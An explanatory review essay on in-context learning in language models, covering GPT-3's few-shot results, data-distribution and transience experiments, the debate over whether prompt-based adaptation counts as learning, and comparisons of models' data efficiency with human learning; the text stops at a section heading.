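# In-context learning as fast, human-like learning: claims and doubts

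## What in-context learning is and where it comes from

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model. For example, a user can give the model a few worked cases and an unfinished one, which the model then completes. Researchers at OpenAI named the ability and showed its range in 2020. Since then, some people have taken it as evidence that machines now learn quickly from little data, as humans do. Others reply that the model only recognises tasks it met in training, or that it keeps nothing it picks up after the conversation ends. The argument mixes three questions: whether this is learning at all, whether it is as fast as human learning, and whether its results last and build up as a person's knowledge does.

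### One prompt, taken apart

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, illustrate the standard case with a prompt of three lines:

```
hello->bonjour
thank you->merci
goodbye->
```

A model that continues with "au revoir" has done in-context learning. The two finished lines are worked examples, called *shots*, so this is a two-shot prompt. With the instruction "Translate English to French" in their place, it would be a zero-shot prompt. The *context* is all the text the model can take into account at once, including the prompt.

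A model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed in use. Its *activations* are the temporary values it computes while processing a text. The French in this example was stored in the weights during *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. An engineer who wanted a better translator could then *fine-tune* the model, which means training its weights further on examples of that one task. In 2020 this typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Storing information by changing the weights is called *in-weights learning*. The two shots above leave the weights unchanged and affect only the activations, while the text is in the context.

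### GPT-3 and the two loops

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave in-context learning its lasting definition in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model GPT-3. They described two nested loops. In the outer loop, pre-training, the model slowly develops a broad set of skills and the ability to recognise patterns. In the inner loop, which they called in-context learning, the model uses those skills to adapt to or recognise a task within a single pass over one text. They called the whole arrangement meta-learning, or learning to learn.

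GPT-3's developers were partly motivated by a comparison with people. They wrote that "humans do not require large supervised datasets to learn most language tasks" and that a short instruction or a couple of demonstrations is often enough. So they tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, giving it no example, one example, or as many as would fit in its context (usually 10 to 100).

Ordinary language benchmarks are poor evidence for learning at test time, because pre-training text is full of translations and answered questions. Brown and colleagues therefore made up tasks that GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen. They took 10,000 frequent words of 5 to 14 letters, distorted them in five ways, and asked the model to recover the originals. In the few-shot condition, the prompt began with 100 solved examples. GPT-3's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

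| Task | Example | No example | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Unscramble, first two and last two letters in place | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.91 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Undo a rotation of the letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.66 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Unscramble, only first and last letters in place | criroptuon → corruption | 2.28 | 8.62 | 15.1 |
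| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

With one example instead of 100, the model lost between a third and almost half of its score on the first four tasks. (Brown and colleagues describe the loss as half or more, but their table shows a smaller one.) With no examples, it could rarely do any of them. Models of every size failed at reversal, no matter how many examples the prompt included.

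From this, Brown and colleagues concluded that the model appears to learn these tasks at test time, because it could not do them beforehand and such artificial puzzles seldom appear in ordinary text. They could not confirm the second point, although the overlaps they found with the training data were mostly palindromes and trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak". The tasks are also harder than they look, because GPT-3 reads text in chunks that average about 0.7 of a word and has to work out the spelling inside each chunk. They also note that an instruction without an example can leave the expected format unclear even to a person, so some of the gain over the zero-shot score may come from the first example clarifying the question.

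In-context learning depended heavily on model size. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million weights, and plotted accuracy on the symbol-removal task against the number of examples in the prompt. The larger the model, the more the same examples improved its accuracy. They also gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked it to use them in sentences. Given that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model wrote a sentence with the past tense "screeghed".

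Brown and colleagues left open what happens in the inner loop. They described a spectrum from recognising a task seen in training to learning a skill from scratch, and thought that GPT-3's place on it probably varied by task. They considered tasks with scrambled or invented words likely cases of new learning, but thought the ability to translate must come from pre-training. On that view, the three-line prompt above only indicates which existing skill to use, and the model learns no French from it. They added that it is not clear how much humans learn from scratch either.

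### Which training data produce it

GPT-3 learned in context even though it had been trained only to predict text. Earlier researchers had obtained in-context learning by designing the training for it, for instance by reshuffling the labels in every exercise so that memorizing them was useless. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) suspected that GPT-3's ability came from properties of the text. Natural language is "bursty": a rare name turns up several times on one page and then not again for a thousand pages. It also has an enormous number of rare words, and many words change meaning with context. The team built an artificial dataset in which they could vary each of these properties separately.

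The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence had eight images, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so memorising the labels worked well. In a bursty sequence, the network could instead copy the label from earlier in the sequence, because the character in the ninth image also appeared three times among the first eight. A second character appeared three times too, so that picking the most common label would not work. In an ordinary sequence, the images were random and the earlier labels seldom helped.

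Two separate tests then revealed which strategy a network had acquired:

- The in-context test used two characters that the network had never seen, four images of each, and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random. Memory is no use here, and guessing gives 50%.
- The in-weights test used familiar characters with their usual labels, but left the character in question out of the first eight. Only memory can help, and guessing succeeds about once in 1,600 tries.

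The more bursty sequences the training data contained, the better the networks did on the in-context test and the worse they did on the in-weights test. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effects, as did increasing it to 12,800, which Chan and colleagues did by rotating and flipping the images. Neither burstiness nor a large number of characters was enough on its own. In-context learning also grew stronger when each character had several possible labels, with one label fixed within each sequence, and when the drawings of each character varied. The effect of varied drawings surprised the team because they make the problem harder, but they make memorising harder still. The common thread seems to be that a network relies on its context when the answer is hard to store in its weights.

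Large language models, however, both memorise and learn in context. GPT-3 knew French and could also use the made-up word "screeg". In the experiments described so far, every character was equally common, whereas word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the probability of the item at rank x is proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 0 all items are equally common, and as α grows a few items make up more of the data. Chan and colleagues found that networks trained at α = 0 learned only in context, while those trained on strongly skewed data memorised the common characters and did not learn in context. Near α = 1 they reported both abilities in one network, which memorised the ten most common characters and used the context for new ones. Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues cautioned that the best value may depend on the details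 of training.

Later work has challenged that "sweet spot". *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2025) gave a comparable task to 530 people and to small networks. Learners saw a ring of images and numbers and could either memorise the number for each image or discover that the right number always sat three steps clockwise from it. People trained on evenly spread images applied the rule to new images 85.7% of the time. Those trained on heavily skewed images (α = 4) did so only 17.0% of the time, but remembered the old answers almost perfectly. The networks also switched strategy around α = 1, where some learned the rule and others memorised, but no single network did both well. Training on a mix, half evenly spread and half skewed, produced both abilities in 62% of the networks and 34% of the people.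 Because the task differs from the Omniglot one, this does not refute the 2022 result outright, but it is evidence against Zipf's law alone as the explanation. Skew may also have a drawback. In a theoretical analysis, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) found that heavy-tailed training data help a model select the right task under changed conditions but harm its generalisation, most of all when data are scarce.

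Architecture also matters, though less than it first seemed. GPT-3 and the networks above are transformers, which have a mechanism called attention that lets each position in a text draw directly on any earlier one. Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. Matched for size and trained on the same data, these never beat chance on the in-context test. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the image task on 13 architectures in 1,512 training runs. Recurrent networks again failed on average, but the best runs of all three recurrent types did learn in context, which Lee and colleagues attributed to luck with the training settings. Attention therefore makes in-context learning easy to acquire but is not strictly necessary for it.

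### The ability can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same set-up for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning rose to a peak and then declined as memorising replaced it, even though every training sequence was bursty and the model could always have found the answer in its context. The training error kept falling, so a developer who watched only that figure would have missed the decline. Deeper networks did not help. A larger number of classes, or a Zipf exponent of 1, delayed the decline. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it over the period tested, but with little or no in-weights learning.

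It is uncertain how general the effect is. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reproduced the decline on Omniglot, though the ability never vanished completely there. On a different artificial dataset, it did not fade at all.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a two-layer transformer to explain why a network would acquire a strategy and then drop it. The strategy that eventually wins is a hybrid of memory and copying from the context. Suppose training has always paired character X with 24 and character Y with 25, and a test sequence swaps the two labels and then asks about X. A network that learns in context answers 25. Late in training, the network instead answers 24 from memory, but it can do so only if 24 appears somewhere in the context for it to copy.

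In both strategies, the second layer finds a label in the context and copies it to the output. The first layer determines which label the second layer copies. Early in training, it tags each label with the image before it, so the second layer can find the label whose image matches the new one. Later the first layer stops doing this, and the second layer copies whichever label training had paired with the new image. When Singh and colleagues trained networks from scratch on data that only in-context learning could solve, progress stalled for a long time. When they transplanted the second layer of a fully trained hybrid network and froze it, in-context learning appeared quickly. So the slow hybrid strategy helps the fast one emerge by building the second layer, which both need, and later displaces it in the first layer. The researchers borrowed the word "coopetition" for this mixture of cooperation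 and competition.

In their account, in-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, which is inexact, while the hybrid strategy links the drawing to a label that never varies. If this gives the hybrid strategy its advantage, in-context learning should persist once the advantage is removed. The team tested this by making one image in the context identical to the image the network had to label. In-context learning persisted in both the two-layer network and a twelve-layer one.

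Other explanations of this loss don't involve competing circuits. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, model training as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. Training favours a simple general strategy early on, and a more complex memorised one once there has been enough data to justify it. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied a task where each prompt gives noisy examples of a linear rule y = β·x, with β drawn from a fixed set of training rules. The best strategy for the training data is pure memorising, which predicts with a weighted average of the known rules. Each rule's weight is exp(−E/2ε²), where E is its summed squared error on the examples in the prompt and ε² is the variance of the noise. The best strategy for new rules is to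 fit β afresh from the prompt. Turnbull and Simon showed that the second strategy is approximately a simplified version of the first, so a learner that picks up simple components before complex ones learns the general solution before it memorises. Their learner was a kernel machine, a type of model with fixed features and no circuits to compete, and its in-context learning showed the same rise and fall. Competition between circuits may well be how a transformer loses the ability, but the loss can also happen without it.

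All of this comes from small networks on artificial tasks, and in 2023 nobody had documented the fading in a large language model. Researchers can now study this in OLMo, a family of language models whose developers release snapshots from training. According to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 can already copy a repeated label in the first snapshot. By 630 billion tokens (pieces of text), it can also find a label by matching the class of the new item, and it can still do so at 3.9 trillion. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) traces a similar shift in the same model, from copying an example's answer to working out the correct one, at roughly 140 to 170 billion tokens. Progress is not always steady. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports tests on the newer OLMo3 models in which the example answers followed a pattern, such as 1, 2,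 3, but the correct answer to the last question did not fit it. The 7-billion-weight model tended to continue the pattern. The 32-billion-weight model more often did the actual task, but that ability suddenly broke down at some points in pre-training.

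## Whether it is learning or recognition

### The frozen-weights argument

One argument against calling this learning is that a learner has to change in order to learn, and a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it. On this view, the model learns nothing from its prompt, however good its answers are. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made this argument in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He said that most use of language models is "static inference", in which a user prompts a frozen model and gets an answer, and the model's state does not adapt to the task at hand.

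A model's weights stay fixed during in-context learning, but its activations change with every example it processes, and its later answers depend on those activations. Fixed weights therefore don't imply that nothing adapts to the task. GPT-3 unscrambled far more words after 100 examples than after none, which it could not have done if no state had adapted.

It is also unclear why learning should require the weights to change. During training, the weights change while the computer's chips stay the same, and people still call this learning. In the same way, the activations change during in-context learning while the weights stay the same. Requiring a lasting change might also exclude some human learning, if people hold what they picked up in the last minute in temporary neural activity. A sceptic can still reasonably define learning as leaving a lasting trace, but the objection is then about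 how long the change persists.

Chollet himself doesn't seem to base his argument on whether the weights change. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* credits recent progress to "test-time adaptation", which comes in two kinds. In test-time training, the system briefly updates some of a model's weights using the task's examples. In test-time search, it works through many possible reasoning steps or solutions, which requires no change to the weights. Chollet also writes that OpenAI's o3, a model previewed in late 2024 that reasons at length before answering, showed signs of genuine fluid intelligence.

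### Context as a change of weights

The reply to the sceptic has a mathematical version. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that a transformer given a prompt produces exactly the output it would produce without the prompt if its weights were changed in a particular way.

In each layer of a transformer, a small feedforward network processes the output of attention. Let a₀ be the output of attention for the current token alone, and a₁ its output when the context is there too. The feedforward network begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W, so with the context it computes Wa₁. To get the same result from a₀, one adds to W the matrix

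ΔW = W(a₁ − a₀)a₀ᵀ / ‖a₀‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a₀ cancels the denominator and leaves W(a₁ − a₀). Adding Wa₀ gives Wa₁, as required. For example, suppose W, a₀ and a₁ are the single numbers 3, 2 and 4. With the context, the layer computes 3 × 4 = 12. The formula gives ΔW = 3, and (3 + 3) × 2 is also 12. This ΔW is the smallest matrix that satisfies the condition. It has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row.

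Dherin and colleagues extend the result to a full stack of layers, where each layer also needs a correction to a constant term. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two computations agreed to a precision of about one in a million.

This weakens the frozen-weights argument. If a change of weights could have produced the same behaviour, it is odd to call it learning only when the weights do change. But the theorem can't establish that in-context learning is learning, because it applies too widely. Context is equivalent to a weight update for any prompt, including one with no examples, and even in an untrained network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

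The equivalent update also differs from ordinary fine-tuning because ΔW depends on the current token and must be recomputed for each one. Dherin and colleagues can approximate these updates with a single fixed one, which they tested on a one-layer model. They also show that the successive updates take the form of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, in which each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. But they acknowledge that any sequence of additions to the weights can be written in that form.

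Their comparison with real fine-tuning is better evidence. They took a transformer pre-trained on linear regression and gave it the same examples once in its context and once as fine-tuning data. The error on new cases fell in a similar way, and the weight changes implied by the in-context examples pointed in similar directions to those from fine-tuning. So on that task, putting examples in the context had a similar effect to a little training. This doesn't establish whether a large language model learns a new rule from its prompt or only selects one it already has.

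### Recognising a known task

Chollet's stronger objection, made in the 2024 interview, is that language models are banks of stored programs and retrieve a suitable one for each new puzzle. Patel countered that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after processing a dictionary and a grammar book in its context. Chollet assumed that the model was reusing a template from its vast training data.

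On the spectrum that Brown and colleagues described, this is *task recognition*: the examples only identify a task the model already knows. At the other end is *task learning*, in which the model gets a new rule from them. Xie and colleagues worked out a theory of task recognition in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022), which a post by the Stanford AI Lab sets out. They suppose that each document in the training data has a hidden "concept", which covers such things as its topic, its format and the relations between its words. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. When a prompt contains several examples of one task, the model can infer the concept they share in the same way. It then answers according to

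p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the tasks it knows. Each further example makes some tasks more probable and others less so.

Suppose a model knows two tasks that could apply to a film review, naming its sentiment and naming its topic. It starts out giving sentiment a probability of 0.1 and topic 0.9. If the task is sentiment, the correct label ("positive" or "negative") follows a review with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. If the task is topic, each of these words follows with probability 0.01. With these invented numbers, Bayes' rule gives the following:

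| Examples in the prompt | Probability of sentiment | Probability of topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% |
| One, correctly labelled | 91% | 9% |
| One, wrongly labelled | 53% | 47% |
| Two, both wrongly labelled | 92% | 8% |
| Two, one right and one wrong | 99% | 1% |

Even a wrong label is evidence for the sentiment task here, because "negative" is a much more likely answer to a question about sentiment than to one about topic. Once the model has inferred that the task is sentiment, it can label the next review correctly from what it learned in pre-training. Real prompts are noisier than ordinary documents because they string unrelated examples together. Xie and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that the inference still succeeds with enough examples if the evidence for the right task outweighs this noise.

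### What happens when the labels are wrong

The theory therefore predicts that a model can do well on a familiar task even if the labels in its prompt are wrong. An ordinary learning algorithm trained on random labels would learn nothing useful. Min and colleagues tested the prediction in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) on 12 models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, the largest being GPT-3. They used 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, and replaced each example's answer with a random choice from the possible answers. According to the Stanford AI Lab, this barely reduced accuracy, and the models still did significantly better than with no examples.

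Other changes to the prompt lowered accuracy more. Accuracy fell by up to 16 percentage points when Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of news text, and by up to the same amount when they replaced the labels with random English words. So the examples helped mainly by showing the kind of text and the possible answers, and much less by pairing each input with its answer.

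This is good evidence for task recognition on familiar tasks. It doesn't show that models can't learn a new pairing of inputs and labels, because on these datasets they had little need to. Random labelling is also a fairly weak test, because in a task with two possible answers about half of the random labels are correct.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues ran a harsher test by switching the labels in the prompt. A model that only recognised the familiar task would keep giving the usual answers. According to Dherin and colleagues, the outcome depended on model size, and larger models did start to learn from the switched labels. The examples in the prompt can therefore override what a model learned in pre-training, which is hard to explain if they only remind it of the usual task.

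The Bayesian account can also explain this result. Add "sentiment with the labels swapped" to the tasks in the example above, and suppose the model's prior makes it a thousand times less likely than ordinary sentiment. Each switched label has probability 0.9 under the swapped task and 0.1 under the ordinary one, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the swapped task by nine. After three such examples the ordinary task is still slightly more likely, but after four the swapped task is more than six times as likely. A model could therefore follow switched labels without learning anything from scratch, if it can already classify sentiment and swap two things.

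The Stanford AI Lab post makes a similar suggestion about an artificial task that mapped sports to kinds of animal, vegetables to kinds of sport, and so on. GPT-3 did the task almost perfectly, although it is unlikely that any training document had taught this mapping. Here the pairing in the examples did matter. The post proposes that the model combined categories it knew with general operations, such as swapping and copying, that are useful in pre-training.

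If a model can combine what it has stored in new ways, the line between recognition and learning is less sharp. A model that can choose only from a short list of stored tasks is recognising, but most people would call it learning if the model could assemble a great many new combinations and use the examples to pick the right one. People also build new rules from concepts they already have. Chollet said in 2024 that a reasoner needs building blocks from memory to put together a new program on the fly, but that language models are very poor at assembling them.

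Familiarity clearly helps language models. The same post describes work by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that GPT-J, an openly available model, did arithmetic better in context when the numbers in the question were common in its training data. Someone who had fully learned multiplication would not depend so much on which numbers came up.

### Nine tasks with little help from language

One way to limit recognition is to use tasks that resemble ordinary text as little as possible. De Wynter (2025) took this approach in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. He collected 1.89 million predictions from each of four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE.

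The nine tasks used binary strings or arbitrary symbols wherever possible. In separate tasks, the model had to decide whether a string contained an even number of zeros, whether one string was the reverse of another, whether a path visited every point of a graph once, and whether a list of moves led out of a maze. The prompts held up to 100 examples. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had truly learned a task would score 95%.

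Accuracy generally rose with more examples. On seven of the nine tasks, the best average accuracy across models came with 50 or 100 examples, more than the handful people usually associate with few-shot learning. In another test, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. Accuracy started very low but came close to the normal level as examples were added, so the examples supplied much of the information the tasks required. Some of the early gain probably came from better formatting, because answers in the wrong format counted as errors and were common when prompts had few examples and no instructions.

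The results varied widely between tasks. The best average was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string, but only 63% for checking a path through a maze. This gap is surprising because a very simple machine that reads its input once and keeps track of a limited number of states can do both. The best average was 16% for computing the final balance of a vending machine, the only task that was not a yes-or-no question.

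De Wynter also compared the models with simple learning algorithms such as decision trees, and reports that these beat the average in-context result on half the tasks. But the results table includes this comparison for only five tasks, and the simple algorithms won on three. The algorithms had trained on 2,000 examples, at least twenty times as many as any prompt contained. The best individual language model beat them on all of the five tasks except counting zeros.

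Another result that favours the sceptics is that GPT-4o did as well or better on average, though less consistently, when every example in its prompt had a negative label. Such examples can't show where the boundary between yes and no lies. De Wynter also tested GPT-4o with random labels, but randomised the test answers too, so the model had no rule to find and the run doesn't replicate the 2022 experiment.

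De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is formally a kind of learning, but not a robust one. This conclusion depends largely on how the paper defines learning. A learner sees examples drawn from some distribution P, and has learned the task if, with high probability, its error stays below a set limit on test cases drawn from *any* distribution Q. De Wynter presents this as a rewording of the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of "probably approximately correct" learning. But Valiant's definition, which allows any P, measures the error on test cases drawn from that same P.

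A learner that has seen only small mazes has no guarantee of success on big ones, whatever method it uses. By the stricter standard, hardly any learning from a limited sample would count. The simple algorithms in de Wynter's comparison also did worse on shifted test data in all but one task, so this weakness doesn't distinguish in-context learning from learning by changing weights.

The weakness was also modest on average. For most combinations of model and prompt, the standard deviation of average accuracy across degrees of shift was about one percentage point. It was greatest with prompts for step-by-step reasoning, reaching four points for GPT-4o. By Valiant's standard, the high scores on matching test data are evidence that models do learn some of these tasks in context, and the low scores are evidence that they fail at others.

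### Recent models and unfamiliar games

The four models de Wynter tested date from 2023 and 2024, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. De Wynter expected models with that training to do better but remain brittle and inconsistent. These models now matter most for this question, and Chollet's tests give some evidence about them.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to resist memorising. Each one shows a few pairs of small grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, models without test-time adaptation rose from 0% to only about 10% on the original puzzles between 2019 and 2025, although developers had scaled them up by a factor of about 50,000. The reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power.

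The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When it launched in March 2026, Chollet still held much the same view as in 2024. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that models know more than any person but have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time".

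Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored as high as 99.9% on the benchmark, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded. Astra turned the unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. This looks much more like assembling a new program than retrieving an old one.

The score depended heavily on what Astra could keep from one step to the next. At the highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the software around it, known as the harness, also preserved its earlier reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness for the score. But the comparison is also evidence that a model can learn while its weights are frozen. The same model did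 much better when it kept more of its working state, so that state must hold much of what it had found out about the game.

In 2024 Chollet told Patel he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapts on the fly to something truly new to it. He also warned that a developer could beat his puzzles by training on enormous numbers of similar ones, and a high score alone can't rule that out. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's result he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for human-level AI earlier. Before the result, he had told Fast Company Middle East that even a near-perfect score would not show human-level ability, because each game takes only minutes to learn and people go on learning for decades.

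## How fast it is compared with human learning

### Two ways of counting the data

Whether in-context learning is fast depends on whether one counts only the examples a trained model needs in its prompt or also the data it processed in training.

Models come fairly close to people in the number of examples they need in the prompt. GPT-3 solved 45% of the symbol-removal puzzles after a single example, though the models in de Wynter's tests usually did best with 50 or 100. But models need far more training data than people do. Brown and colleagues listed among GPT-3's limitations that it was pre-trained on much more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

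In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that someone who takes in 2,000 words an hour will have encountered about 200 million by adulthood. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong uses a round figure of 100 million for a 12-year-old. That is probably too high, because extrapolating from estimates for children under four gives only tens of millions. The table compares these figures with the amount of training data used for three models, treating a token as roughly a word.

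| Learner | Words or tokens | Compared with the adult |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 12 | 100 million | half |
| Young adult | 200 million | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 1,500 times |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 15 trillion | 75,000 times |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 40 trillion | 200,000 times |

Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold. That is true only at the top of his range for the most advanced models (tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens), but even the smaller ratios are enormous.

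### Whether pre-training should count

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that the gap is real but doubts that it matters. He explained why in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A model starts from random weights, while a human brain starts with a great deal of structure from evolution. Amodei therefore places pre-training somewhere between evolution and what a person learns growing up, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, the trillions of tokens mostly serve to produce a learner, and its speed should be judged by how it learns after pre-training. Amodei says that models with a million tokens of context are very good at adapting within it.

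Patel asked why, in that case, companies spend so much on teaching models separate skills. They build practice environments where a model learns by trial and error to use one tool, such as the messaging program Slack. A model that could learn as it works would seem not to need these environments.

Amodei answered that the aim is to get models to generalise, not to cover every skill. He compared training in practice environments to early pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. A model could then continue a list of house sizes and prices by doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that list. He expects models to generalise from practice environments in the same way once the environments are varied enough.

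This explains why a developer would train on many skills at once, but not why each one takes so much data. Patel pursues this question in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published four months after the interview. He reports that each new professional skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample answers and grading rules, and that a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. If pre-training were simply the model's evolution and childhood, the model should be able to learn later skills with about as little teaching and practice as an adult needs.

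The objection is strong against training by weight changes. It applies less directly to in-context learning, because a developer may want a skill in the weights even if a model could learn it from a long prompt. With the skill in its weights, the model can use it in every conversation without examples from the user.

Patel also doubts the comparison with evolution. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of the largest models take up terabytes. The genome is too small to hold anything like a set of trained weights. He thinks evolution supplied something closer to the settings and goals of the learning process, and that the brain still does the equivalent of training within one lifetime. If so, people may have a better way of learning, as well as a head start from evolution.

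### Prior knowledge and brain size

The LessWrong post defends the models differently, arguing that people learn new tasks quickly mainly because they already know so much. It cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues with a simple platform game. Players normally finished the game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the researchers disguised the objects so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a monster by its looks. Many said they had resorted to memorising moves. By the same reasoning, the post says, a teenager's 30 hours of learning to drive build on almost two decades of other experience.

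Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the post criticises, agreed in the comments that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with the whole training of a self-driving car. But he pointed out that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then practise on real roads for 30 hours and drive as well as a person. He argued that car companies would have used such an algorithm if it existed. The post's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving, but conceded that some algorithmic ideas are still missing.

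The post also estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as is in a leading model's text corpus, so the child may not have had less data than the model. Byrnes and Patel reply that people born blind are just as intelligent as others, except at tasks that depend on sight. The amount of visual data therefore can't explain why people learn quickly.

Brain size is another candidate. The post puts the human brain at about 150 trillion synapses, well above its estimates of the number of weights in any current model, and larger models need less data to reach the same error. Patel answers with the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022:

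error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. If a developer splits a fixed computing budget optimally between N and D, the weights term is β/α times the data term, or 0.82 times with the published values (α = 0.34, β = 0.28). In an infinitely large model the weights term would be zero, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error. The model could then use about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)), which Patel rounds to ten, but the gap is a factor of 75,000. The law may not hold so far outside the range in which it was fitted, but it gives no reason to think that size alone would close the gap.

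The argument from prior knowledge is a good reason to compare a trained model with an educated adult when both face something new, but it doesn't explain how the adult learned so much from so few words.

### From ten examples to thousands

By 2024 some models could take in thousands of examples, far more than GPT-3, and several groups studied how much the extra examples helped, including Google DeepMind in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues used five classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points, and by as much as 50.8, for a version of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 adapted to long contexts.

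Some of that gain is unsurprising, because four of the five tasks had at least 50 categories and ten examples left most categories with no example at all. Stronger models also gained less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved at first on a task with 151 categories but soon levelled off, and part of their improvement came from learning which labels were allowed.

How accuracy grows with the number of examples depends on the task. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples on nine of ten image datasets, so going from 10 examples to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that in-context learning often follows a power law, in which each doubling of the examples cuts the prediction error by a similar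 proportion. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) found that Gemini improved steadily with more examples on knowledge-based tasks but gained nothing from them on two reasoning tasks.

Bertsch and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this pattern. They processed the examples in small blocks, so that each example could affect only its near neighbours, and let only the final question draw on all of them. Accuracy hardly fell, so they infer that the model mostly looks up the examples most like the question and does little to combine the examples into a general rule. Looking up similar examples is more useful for sorting bank messages than for solving a puzzle that needs several steps of reasoning.

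They also compared prompting with fine-tuning the same model. With few examples, prompting generally beat a popular form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most of the datasets, but only with far more examples than the context could hold.

### Measured against an ideal learner

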